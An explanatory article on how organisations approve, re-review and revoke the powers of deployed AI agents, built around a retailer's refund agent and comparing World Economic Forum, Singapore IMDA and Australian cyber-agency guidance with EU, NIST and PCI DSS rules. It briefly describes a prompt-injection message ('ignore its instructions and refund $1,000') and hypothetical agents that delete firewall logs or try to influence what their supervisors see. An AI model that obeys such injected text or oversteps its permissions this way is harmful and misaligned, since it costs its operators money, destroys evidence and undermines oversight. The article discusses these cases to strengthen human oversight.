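# Human review of deployed AI agents: second reviewers, scheduled re-review of permissions, and who may approve high-risk capabilities

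## What is reviewed when an AI agent is given powers

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. An organisation that deploys one has to decide what it may do, such as which records it may read, whom it may write to and whether it may move money. Human review of deployed agents means making those decisions, revisiting them later and reversing them where necessary. Rules for this review mostly settle whether one person may approve a power alone, how soon somebody must re-examine the approval, and who may grant or revoke the power.

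### Agents, tools and capabilities

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. On its own it can do little more than answer questions. A tool is software that the agent can use to do more, such as search a database, send an email or start a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three kinds: tools that fetch information, tools that act on other systems, and other agents that serve as tools.

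Plenty of older software also reads databases and sends emails, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent picks its next tool based on what the last one returned. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, makes the same distinction. It treats a fully scripted workflow as automation, however complicated, and says an agent makes sense where people can describe the goal and the limits but not the steps.

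Here, a capability is a single power that an organisation grants to an agent, such as issuing refunds or deleting records. AI researchers use the word for what a model is able to do in general. It also has an older meaning in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses it for an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use a particular file. An agent may be able to write a refund into the accounts without having permission to do so. Organisations that the World Economic Forum worked with could describe what their agents were able to do, but struggled to define what the agents should be allowed to do.

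### A retailer's refund agent

For example, a retailer might have a customer-service agent that can read orders and draft replies. An employee checks and sends each draft, and issues any refund the customer is due. The customer-service team now wants the agent to issue refunds of up to $500 on its own.

The retailer keeps a permission manifest, a written, versioned list of the agent's capabilities with their limits and conditions. A short one, with the team's request entered in it, might look like this:

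| Capability | Status | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Permitted | Only the orders of the customer in the conversation |
| Draft replies | Permitted | An employee reads and sends every reply |
| Issue refunds | Requested | Up to $500 each without an employee; above $500 an employee decides |
| Change a customer's payment details | Prohibited | No exceptions |

The new line differs in kind from the two permitted ones because an employee can delete a foolish reply the agent drafts, but a foolish refund is paid before anyone reads the draft announcing it. A high-risk capability is one that the organisation or a rule defines as seriously damaging or hard to reverse if misused. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether people can undo the change, what account permissions it needs and how much money is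 at stake.

OpenAI describes refund approval as a good job for an agent because it requires judgement about exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. But it also lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that a human should oversee until confidence in the agent grows. OpenAI doesn't say how large, so the retailer has to decide whether a $500 refund counts.

### Approving once and approving every time

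An employee currently approves each refund before it happens (per-action approval). The team is asking for standing approval, which is permission to use a capability without asking each time.

A reviewer has different evidence when approving a single refund than when giving an agent standing approval to issue refunds. An employee who approves one refund can look at the order, the amount and the complaint, and judge whether this customer should get the money. A manager who signs a standing approval is judging future refunds, using test results, a record of the agent's past drafts, the limits in the manifest and some idea of what customers will try. If she gets it wrong, the mistake can repeat with every refund until someone notices.

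But per-action approval takes much more staff time than a standing approval. Suppose customers make 300 refund claims a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Per-action approval then takes ten hours of staff time a day, and adding a second reviewer (another person who must agree before an approval takes effect) makes it twenty. A second reviewer for the standing approval might spend a single afternoon on it. So a rule that "two people must approve refunds" could be easy to follow or unworkable, depending on whether it applies to each refund or to the standing approval.

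Revocation means withdrawing a capability or all of an agent's access. If the retailer wrongly grants the agent the power to issue refunds, it loses money, whereas wrongly revoking that power makes customers wait longer and employees go back to issuing refunds by hand. This difference is a reason to make revoking easier than granting, at least in this case.

*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes practical difficulties with revoking access. An owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it can let the user finish, which may expose sensitive data, or cut the user off, which may cause serious disruption. The same problem could arise if the refund agent loses its access after promising a customer a refund but before sending it. The paper also warns that if a system stores the result of a permission check to save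 time, somebody has to update that result when the permission changes. Otherwise the payment system can keep accepting the agent's requests after a manager has removed the refund line from the manifest.

The team's request leaves three questions open.

An organization has to decide whether a second person must approve the agent's powers. The customer-service manager wants quicker answers for customers. A colleague in finance, who has no such target, might see a problem that she has missed. His review will also take time, and he may simply trust her.

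The review can cover when the grant will be reconsidered. The retailer could set a date for a re-review, when it would decide again whether the agent should keep its capabilities. It could name triggers, which are events such as a new tool or an incident that require a re-review before that date. It could also set an expiry, so that the permission ends unless someone renews it.

Decisions to approve or withdraw a capability involve two roles, each held by a named person. The deployment owner is accountable for what the agent does in its workflow, and the risk owner accepts, for the organisation, the risk of granting the capability. In a small organisation one person may hold both roles, and late on a Saturday neither owner may be at work. An approval also controls less than it seems to if other people can change what it covers. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that to find out whether someone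 can get at a file, one must ask who has access now, who can change the access list, and who can change who can change it. If anyone on the customer-service team can raise a $500 limit to $5,000, the risk owner's approval of the $500 limit does little to restrict the agent.

### Where the rules come from

The practice of requiring a second person long predates AI agents, and its best-known use is with nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule*, from President and the Bomb, quotes the US Air Force's stated aim for its two-person rule, which is that no one acting alone can perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. In American missile silos, two keys sit too far apart for one person to turn both. The aim covers mistakes as well as sabotage, and a second person may be much better at stopping one than the other.

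The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) required each member of a two-person team to have technical knowledge of the task, know the safety and security requirements, and stand where he or she could detect a wrong or unauthorised act and respond to it. For the most vulnerable configurations, such as exposed conventional explosive, both people had to watch every operation. Someone read the procedure aloud before the work began, and the team documented its completion afterwards. By that standard, a finance colleague who approves the refund capability without looking at the agent's record does not count as a second reviewer.

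Banks have a milder version, maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another confirms it before it goes out. This is much like a company requiring two signatures on a cheque. Both rely on separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. The people involved can have different roles. For example, one clerk may prepare a payment voucher, a manager may approve it and another clerk may issue the cheque. The two clerks can swap jobs from one payment to the next, provided that neither issues a cheque on their own voucher.

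David Clark and David Wilson brought this accounting habit into computer security in 1987. *Commercial Security* summarizes their argument that most businesses need correct records more than secret ones, and that separating functions is an important way to get them. The refund request looks worse in this light, because an agent that both judges a claim and pays it combines two steps that a careful retailer might have split between two employees.

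Saltzer and Schroeder had already made the general case for requiring a second key, which they called "separation of privilege". In *Basic Principles of Information Protection* they credited the observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch as examples. Once different programs, organisations or individuals hold the two keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. A retailer might therefore give the second key to a separate program that refuses any refund on an order that has already had one.

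Their argument depends on the two reviewers checking independently. If the customer-service manager and her finance colleague both rely on the same incorrect test report, a single error can lead both to approve. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on how often the two would miss the same thing.

The practice of re-reviewing permissions comes from managing employees' access. People change jobs within a company and keep their old permissions because nobody has a pressing reason to remove them. The usual remedy is periodic recertification, in which a manager receives a list of what each employee can access and confirms or withdraws each item. This applies what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions its job needs.

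They also held that a system should refuse access by default, so that people have to justify granting a permission rather than refusing it. An expiry date extends this default to permissions already granted, which lapse unless someone justifies renewing them. Without one, the agent keeps the refund capability even if nobody finds time to review it.

### What is different about an agent

All these customs developed around people, who bring unwritten limits with them. Duet (2026) argues in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that agents lack such limits, so the organisation has to supply them. A new clerk with authority to refund $500 would probably consult a supervisor at the fortieth claim from one address, but nothing in the retailer's manifest requires the agent to do so. The World Economic Forum compares taking on an agent to hiring an employee, but only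 in structure, because an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose.

The most obvious difference between an agent and an employee is speed. The manifest caps each refund at $500 but doesn't limit the number of refunds. An employee who issued the maximum every two minutes would pay out $15,000 in an hour, while an agent that issued it every ten seconds would pay out $180,000. A reviewer who considers only the $500 cap would underestimate the possible loss. The Forum suggests spending caps and rate limits, and a daily limit on total refunds would be an obvious addition to the refund line.

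Someone approving a scripted program can read the script, but someone approving an agent can read only its limits and a sample of its past behaviour. The agent's next step depends partly on what customers write to it. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The message fails if the payment software enforces the $500 limit, but it may succeed if the limit is only written in the agent's instructions. Even an enforced limit doesn't stop a customer who uses the same method to ask for $400.

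An agent can also change while its paperwork stays the same. The retailer's supplier may replace the underlying model, or an engineer may connect a new tool, and the agent may then treat the same complaint differently. A manager recertifying an employee's access mainly checks whether the job has changed. Someone reviewing an agent also has to check whether the system now running is still the one that was tested and approved. The World Economic Forum notes that agents often share a model, so one weakness can spread through the whole collection. A company with many agents may therefore have to check all of them at once.

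The last difficulty is with the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. An employee who has seen the agent recommend two hundred sensible refunds will be tempted to skim the next one, and may miss a bad one. The Forum warns that tiredness and volume can turn checks into routine approvals, that agents may act faster than people can review, and that supervisors may lack the expertise to judge a model's reasoning. Its remedies include rotating the approvers, saving their attention for consequential actions, and testing them on cases with known answers. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, so it reports their experience and does not measure the size of the effect.

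Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily remove the bias. If the finance colleague sees the agent's recommendation with the first employee's approval attached, he has two reasons to agree before he looks at the order. The retailer could hide the first employee's decision until the colleague has made his own, but the agent's recommendation would still give him a reason to agree.

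## What guidance written for AI agents says

Three documents from 2026 discuss at length how an organisation should grant and review an agent's powers. The World Economic Forum's playbook, published in May, includes a detailed form to complete before an agent is deployed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the joint work of six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

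All three are advice, unlike the statutes and security standards that bind some organisations. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, presented IMDA's framework as guidance in its launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The six agencies describe their text as general material, and the Forum expects organisations to adapt its form to their needs.

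### The Forum's authorization profile

The form, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, is a much fuller version of the retailer's permission manifest and covers one agent in one workflow. A retailer that used the same agent for refunds and delivery scheduling would need two profiles, because a capability that is harmless in one job may be dangerous in the other.

Agents that work together as one system share a profile, and none can pass on a permission it lacks. If the refund agent calls a second agent, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. Small agents that employees build for their own use don't need a profile at first, but the World Economic Forum would require one once the agent connects to company systems, works across teams or does something with serious consequences.

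The profile has seven sections. The right-hand column shows what the retailer might write in each.

| Section | What it records | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its limits and its deployment owner | Settles refund claims from consumers, not businesses; the customer-service manager owns it |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, kinds of data and countries involved | Order database, payment system, customers' addresses, one country |
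| C. Authority and consequential events | Which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, and what checks they need | Drafting permitted, refunds conditional, changes to payment details prohibited |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | Payment software rejects any refund above $500 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The results needed before release, and before any increase in power | A maximum error rate on 1,000 past claims |
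| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what staff change | Every refund, complaint and software update |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the agent, how often they review it and what brings a review forward | Two signatures, a review date and a list of triggers |

The retailer would fill in the first three sections of the profile and plan the next two before anyone built the refund capability. Engineers would then build the controls and run the tests. Just before release, the retailer would switch on the monitoring for section F and sign section G. After that, staff would keep the profile up to date for as long as the agent was in use.

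Section C contains a register of consequential events, which are actions an agent might take that have serious legal, financial, security or similar effects. Each entry gives the action, why it matters, whether staff can reverse it, what check it must pass, who approves it and where to take a problem. For refunds, the retailer might write that money leaves the company and is rarely recovered. The payment software would check the amount and the order's refund history, a supervisor would approve doubtful claims, and the finance team would settle disputes.

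The approver named in the register decides on individual refunds and need not be one of the people who gave the agent the capability. The Forum accepts that fixed software rules can make the checks when an agent acts very often. It still wants a named approver for every entry, but it doesn't explain what that person does when software makes the check. Presumably the approver handles the claims that the software rejects. A retailer could therefore fill in the register correctly without anyone looking at an ordinary $40 refund before the money goes out.

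Section D should make that less worrying, because it requires every limit in section C to have a technical control that the agent can't get around in normal operation. The Forum also doesn't want a critical limit to depend only on a second AI watching the first.

In section E, the retailer sets the amount of testing according to the risk of the deployment. The tests cover both how well the agent does the job and whether it stays within its limits. A promotion gate is the evidence that the retailer must see before it gives the agent more power. The retailer might ask for three months of accurate refunds at a $500 limit before it considers raising the limit to $1,000.

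### Who has to agree

The Forum places its first formal approval at the end of the design stage. Both the deployment owner and the risk owner must approve the profile before engineers start to build. For the refund agent, the owners might be the customer-service manager and the head of finance. At this point they have a plan, including a test plan, but no test results.

They sign again before release, once the results are available. Security or compliance staff may also have to sign, depending on how risky the retailer judges the agent to be. The early approval lets the head of finance stop a bad idea before the company has paid for it. By the second approval, the manager may have promised her team a working agent, and refusing will be harder.

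The playbook requires two approvals, but these may not amount to two independent reviews. It doesn't require the two owners to be different people, though it does tell organisations to settle in advance what happens when the person running the agent and the risk owner disagree, which suggests that the roles are meant for two people. It also doesn't ask the owners to decide separately or to repeat each other's checks, so both may rely on the same test report.

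IMDA asks for human approval at important points in an agent's work and does not mention a second approver in its chapter on human accountability. It suggests four kinds of action that might need approval:

- actions with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in medicine or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
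- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the job
- anything the agent's user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A refund is a payment, so a retailer that adopted the whole list would have an employee approve every refund and would turn down the customer-service team's request. But under IMDA's framework, it is also acceptable to require human approval only for payments above a set amount. IMDA concedes that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do when there are many of them. IMDA leaves the retailer to decide whether $500 is the right amount.

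IMDA tries to improve review by the existing approver, whereas the Forum adds another. It suggests giving the employee a short request instead of a long log. In harder cases, such as a plan with many steps, she should be able to edit the plan as well as accept or reject it. Employees should learn to spot common faults, such as reasoning that contradicts itself or a reference to an outdated policy. The organisation should also audit its approvals regularly to check whether they still work. These audits could matter a good deal to the retailer. If an employee approved all 300 of yesterday's refunds, her approval record would look the same whether every refund was good or she had stopped reading.

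The six cyber agencies are stricter about what an agent may do alone. They want a human to approve any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, before it happens. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs or audit records, the request has to wait until a person has looked at it.

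The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write to the whole file system, so it installs the patch and also deletes the logs, destroying evidence. A human who had to approve the deletion would have a fair chance of noticing the problem, even if the rest of the request looked routine.

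The agencies also suggest more approvals for actions with higher stakes. Several agents would have to agree to an action with moderate stakes, and a human would also have to approve one with high stakes. The retailer's second reviewer might then be another agent that reads the same complaint and votes on the refund, which would cost far less than a second employee. But agents often share a model, as the Forum warned, and the same dishonest customer can fool two copies of one model. The agencies recommend independent systems for monitoring agents, but they don't ask for the approving agents to use different models.

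The agencies might not let an agent pay refunds at all. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, but much of their guidance is about controlling high-impact actions. The two are compatible if the controls are meant to catch an agent that acts outside its low-risk task, and the agencies do ask for mechanisms to prevent that. On this reading, the retailer should keep the agent drafting replies and leave refunds to employees.

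The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals in August. It told them to avoid giving agents broad access and to keep a human reviewing, approving and monitoring what the agents do.

The Digital Transformation Agency, another part of the Australian government, seems to allow more than the cyber agencies do. In its addendum on agents for government bodies, it accepts either a human in the loop, who takes part in the agent's decisions, or a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. For irreversible or high-risk actions, it asks for processes that let a human intervene. A department could arguably meet that requirement with an official who watches payments go out and has a stop button. The cyber agencies would want the official to approve a payment before it goes out, which is safer when the payment could go through before the official can stop it.

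### When somebody has to look again

The Forum requires a schedule of reviews but lets each organisation choose the interval. An organisation must choose one before it can finish section G and release the agent. It must also repeat its tests at intervals it chooses, to see whether the agent has got worse. A retailer could choose a month or three years and comply either way. The playbook gives no consequence for missing a review date, so an approval apparently stays in force when its review is overdue.

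The organisation must authorise the agent again after an incident, when its behaviour drifts, or when its scope, context, tools, authority or risk rating changes. For the refund agent, triggers would include a rise in the cap from $500 to $600, a connection to the loyalty-points system and a launch in another country. Drift is harder to recognise than a new tool, and the Forum relies on people who know the work to tell normal variation from a real problem. An agent that approves more refunds in January may be faulty, or customers may be returning Christmas presents.

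The Forum wants staff to contain an agent immediately, before any review, if it starts to collect unusual amounts of data or passwords, or tries to influence what its supervisors see.

A change of model is a less obvious case. The Forum lists swapping models among the improvements that staff might make to an agent, and it leaves them to work out whether an improvement affects what they approved. The manager who wants a faster model would therefore help decide whether it needs a new approval. She might honestly see the change as maintenance, since the agent's job, tools and limits would stay the same. But the playbook also ties test results to the exact version of the system tested. Read strictly, this means that an agent with a new model has no valid test results and should be tested again. The playbook would be clearer if its list of triggers included a new model.

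The six agencies use an invented scenario to show why an organisation should review an agent's permissions again after approving them. A company gives an agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can manage purchasing, and checks the permissions only on the day it starts. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and gains all of its permissions, including permission to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how unchanged permissions can become more dangerous as more comes to depend on the agent that holds them.

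Most of the agencies' remedies work on a much shorter timescale than a yearly review. The agencies want software to check an agent's permission at every request, because a system that checks only at start-up may act on an approval that no longer exists. They also want an agent's credentials to expire when the job is finished, and any extra rights granted for one step to end with that step. If an agent delegates part of its authority to another, they want the delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

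These measures stop an agent from using a permission after a manager has withdrawn it, but they don't help her decide whether to withdraw it. Software that checks the manifest before each refund will still find "up to $500" after fraudsters have learned to ask for $490, so somebody has to reconsider the limit itself.

The agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful access, and regular audits of changes to agents' identities and privileges. They also recommend that organisations periodically compare their register of approved agents with the agents actually running, to find any that nobody approved. They don't specify how many days should pass between these checks. The incidents they recommend reviewing first include cases where a human reviewer refused an action. Records of these refusals are useful, though a company could easily discard them. If a retailer's employees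 keep refusing the agent's refunds on one product, the retailer may need to re-examine the agent's standing approval as well as those customers' requests.

IMDA's chapters on agents' limits and on human accountability set no date for reconsidering an agent's permissions. IMDA recommends regular audits of the people who approve actions, and its framework otherwise relies on introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously. These audits might lead the retailer to reconsider the agent's permissions, but only if the auditors were examining those too.

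IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, a series of legal articles, the new version keeps the same four-part structure and incorporates comments from more than 60 organisations. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that it adds human approvals and access controls to its description of an agent's components, and includes case studies of organisations dealing with problems such as automation bias. A retailer that approved its agent in January under the first version, and scheduled its next review for a year later, would not check the agent against version 1.5 until about eight months after its publication.

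### Who may grant a power and who may take it away

The Forum wants a named person to be responsible for each of five decisions: what the agent is for, how much authority it gets, whether the risk is acceptable, who supervises its consequential actions and who approves later changes. The risk owner approves the first grant of authority and every increase. The playbook doesn't specify how senior the risk owner should be. It asks the organisation's leaders to endorse a general policy on agents that sets out who can approve a release and who can call for a new authorisation.

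A different person, the on-call operations owner, supervises the agent while it runs and has the day-to-day power to intervene. Before release, the organisation must have tested that it can pause the agent, withdraw its access and return the work to people without delay. The playbook doesn't state that the operations owner may do all this alone, but he probably can, because having to reach the head of finance outside working hours would cause a delay. One person could therefore stop an agent that two people had to approve. Restarting the agent takes longer, since an incident triggers a new authorization.

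When an organisation retires an agent, it should disable the agent's tools, remove its credentials, give its tasks to a person or another system, and record each step in the profile. Otherwise the retailer might stop using the refund agent but leave an account that can still pay refunds.

IMDA is more specific about seniority, though it presents its allocation of duties as an illustration. Leaders decide which uses of agents to permit and what data the agents may access. Leaders are board members, senior executives, managing directors or heads of department, so the head of customer service at a large company would qualify. Product teams then design, test and monitor the agent, and security teams set the minimum protections.

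Its most useful rule on approval is that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has herself, and that the organisation should record any authority she delegates. A clerk who may refund $100 couldn't let an agent refund $500. The rule is easy to understand, and software can enforce it. But it doesn't fully solve the retailer's problem, because the customer-service manager may well have authority to refund $500 herself, and an agent with the same limit could pay out far faster than she could.

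IMDA asks for procedures to take a faulty agent offline but doesn't say who should use them. It also notes that a company that buys its agents from a supplier may not get enough control over them. It suggests checking whether the product provides a separate identity for each agent, keys with limited access and a log of the tools the agent has used. If it doesn't, the company can choose another product, build its own or give the agent a narrower job.

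The six agencies leave each organisation to decide who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but they say agents must not change their own privileges. They also explain software's role in revocation more clearly than the other two do. They say an organisation should set up rules in advance that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent does something unexpected. At the retailer, a program could suspend the refund capability late on a Saturday night after a run of identical claims, and customers would wait until somebody looked into it. The agencies don't say who may restore the permissions, though that decision calls for more judgement than suspending them.

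### British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has so far covered agents in less detail than the three documents above. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, summarises the findings of the FCA's work with several firms on advanced AI and cyber security. The summary lists human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on a model's permissions as examples of guardrails. The firms told the FCA that human oversight remains critical even as AI automates more of the work.

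More guidance should follow soon. In January 2026 the FCA began the Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail financial services. According to the law firm TLT, the review forecasts that by 2030 people will move from doing tasks with AI as a tool towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing the results. If that is right, British banks will approve fewer individual actions and give more standing approvals, each of which will matter more.

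A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA will leave its main existing regimes as they are, including the one that makes senior managers personally accountable. The firm expects the FCA to clarify how these regimes apply to autonomous AI and, later this year, to publish a document on good and poor practice. That document could be the first to show British banks what the FCA thinks of a particular arrangement for approving agents.

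### The three documents compared

Only the Forum's playbook specifies how many approvals an agent needs, which is two. Neither the playbook, the six agencies' guidance, nor IMDA's January chapters on limits and accountability specify the number of days between reviews. The table uses those chapters for IMDA.

| | World Economic Forum | IMDA, January version | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
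|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Two owners approve the design and then the release, but may be the same person | None mentioned; a human approves important actions | Other agents; a human as well when stakes are high |
| Interval | Required, but the organisation chooses it | None for permissions; "regular" audits of human oversight | "Regular" audits and outside reviews; short expiry times for credentials and delegated authority |
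| Triggers | Changes to scope, context, tools, authority or risk rating; incidents; drift | None listed for reviewing permissions; alerts for unusual behaviour | Unexpected behaviour restricts permissions; refused actions get early review |
| Approver | Deployment owner and risk owner, with security or compliance where required | Leaders permit uses; users can't grant more than they hold | Left to the organisation, never the agent |
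| Revoker | By implication, the on-call operations owner | Not named | Software, under rules set in advance |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

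## Binding rules that fix a number of reviewers, a review date or an approving rank

Guidance for AI agents leaves most of the numbers to the organisation, but some binding rules are more exact. Two people must confirm certain face matches, a company must recheck its employees' access to payment systems every six months, and three senior Pentagon officials must agree before work starts on certain weapons. None of these rules was written for office agents, and most don't apply to the retailer's refund agent, though the payment rule may already bind the retailer.

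### Two people to confirm an identification

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily traits with a database. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* forbids an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

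This is per-action approval, because the two people check every match the organisation wants to act on. The Act also requires human oversight of other high-risk systems, but Article 14 sets no number of overseers for them. It requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system.

The Act's preamble makes the two-person rule easier to satisfy. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by Holistic AI, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system. An automatic log entry for each check could be enough proof. A security guard who runs a search could confirm the match himself and send it to a colleague in another company. Neither text explains what "separately" rules out, so it is unclear whether the colleague may see the guard's answer first.

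The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. The exception can remove the second reviewer in cases where a wrong match leads to an arrest, though police may have good reasons to want a quick answer.

No organisation has to follow Article 14(5) yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. The regulation did not change the two-person rule itself. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages that the regulation changed, and Article 14 has no such label.

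Some systems will be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A shopping centre could install face recognition in November 2027 and, without such a change, perhaps never need a second reviewer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment was final, and still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems.

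An AI agent that did this kind of identification could fall directly under Article 14(5). The European Commission's page of examples, *Biometrics*, includes software that identifies a burglary suspect from a camera on private property, but excludes unlocking a phone or checking the identity of someone who calls a bank. The two-person rule would therefore probably not apply if the retailer's agent checked a caller's voice against that customer's own account. It probably would apply if the retailer also let the agent search its camera footage for suspected thieves, assuming other laws allowed the search.

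Adding one line to a permission manifest could therefore change the retailer's legal position. The European Commission says in its draft that whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the supplier's instructions, advertising and contracts all help to establish. A general-purpose product counts as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A customer who changes a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

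Having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk label. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as making human oversight a duty that comes with the label, because a human's involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes. Bodies that assess high-risk systems use these codes to specify which technologies they want permission to assess. The entry contains no rule on who must approve an agent or how often.

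Ordinary refunds aren't among the Act's high-risk areas, which the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and justice. The Act may still require the retailer's chat service to disclose that it is an AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, that duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for tools that help a human who delivers the final response. The exception should cover the refund agent while an employee reads and sends every reply, but it would stop applying if the agent began answering customers by itself.

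If Article 14(5) governed refunds, two trained employees, each with authority to refuse, would have to check every claim before the money went out, even for a $40 refund. These checks would take the twenty hours of staff time a day calculated earlier. The customer-service team couldn't have its standing approval, however low the limit.

But the rule wouldn't require a second person to agree when the retailer first gave the agent the refund capability. It covers what an organisation does with a system's output, so the customer-service manager could still sign the manifest alone.

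### Two people to authorise a command or a change

US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for their information systems. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. Its control AC-3(2), reproduced by myctrl.tools in *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, sets the number of approvers at two and leaves a blank for the commands or other actions that need them.

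A federal agency could write "deleting audit records" in the blank in AC-3(2) and leave everything else to one person. It could also leave the control out, because NIST's baselines, its standard selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, don't include it. The control binds an agency only if the agency, or somebody with power over it, selects it.

In its explanation, NIST concentrates on insider threats, meaning harm by people who already have access. It suggests rotating approvers so that they have less chance to collude. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

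The EU rule targets incorrect matches, so it requires competence and separate verification. AC-3(2) requires two authorised individuals but doesn't require the second to repeat the first one's work. That may be enough to stop a dishonest clerk, who would need an accomplice, but it offers less protection against a mistake both people make. Experiments can test whether a second reviewer catches more mistakes in practice.

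AC-3(2) doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent inside a federal system can carry out commands that the agency has put on its list. The approvers must be "individuals", which seems to rule out the six cyber agencies' suggestion that agents could approve one another's actions. A second agent might still be a useful check, but it wouldn't count as one of the two approvers.

A related control comes closer to governing who approves a capability. As worded in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, it requires dual authorization for changes to whichever system components and system-level information the organisation names. If the retailer named the permission manifest and the refund limit in its payment software, nobody could raise that limit from $500 to $5,000 alone.

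Both controls use the verb "enforce", so the software has to block the change until both people have approved it. Two signatures on a form wouldn't satisfy CM-5(4) if an engineer could still change the limit alone.

For the retailer, this would be far less work than two checks on every refund, because the limit might change only a few times a year. The retailer could add refunds above $500 to its AC-3(2) list and leave smaller ones to the agent, but NIST wouldn't tell it whether $500 was a sensible threshold.

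### Six months for people's accounts, no fixed period for software

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle payment cards. Card companies and banks impose it through contracts, not legislation, so a retailer that accepts cards has probably agreed to it. Version 4.0.1 sets different rules for accounts that people use and accounts that software uses.

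Requirement 7.2.4 covers accounts used by people. In the text that myctrl.tools reproduces, a company must review all user accounts, including suppliers' accounts, and their privileges at least once every six months. It must check that each person's access still suits their job and correct any that doesn't. Management must then acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The requirement was recommended practice until it became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Cloudaware's *7.2.4 All user accounts and related access privileges* gives the same six-month interval under version 4.0.1.

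Software accounts have their own rule, requirement 7.2.5.1, which sets no fixed review interval. Cloudaware's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges* requires companies to review these accounts "periodically", at an interval each company sets through a targeted risk analysis, a written assessment of what could go wrong and how likely it is. The other requirements are much the same as for people's accounts: the access must suit the function, somebody must correct any that doesn't, and management must acknowledge the result. The standard also calls for companies to review the risk analysis at least once every twelve months, so someone may notice if the interval has been neglected.

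The standard's rules for application and system accounts probably apply to AI agents. WithPCI reproduces the standard's explanation that some of its access rules cover these accounts, also called service accounts. Delinea's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance* argues that AI agents are subject to the same requirements. Delinea has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access-control software, and it doesn't speak for the body that writes the standard. But its reading fits the wording, since an agent with its own login is software using an account.

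Oddly, this means the retailer must review a clerk's access within six months if she issues a few refunds a day, but can set any review deadline it can justify for the agent, which could issue hundreds a day.

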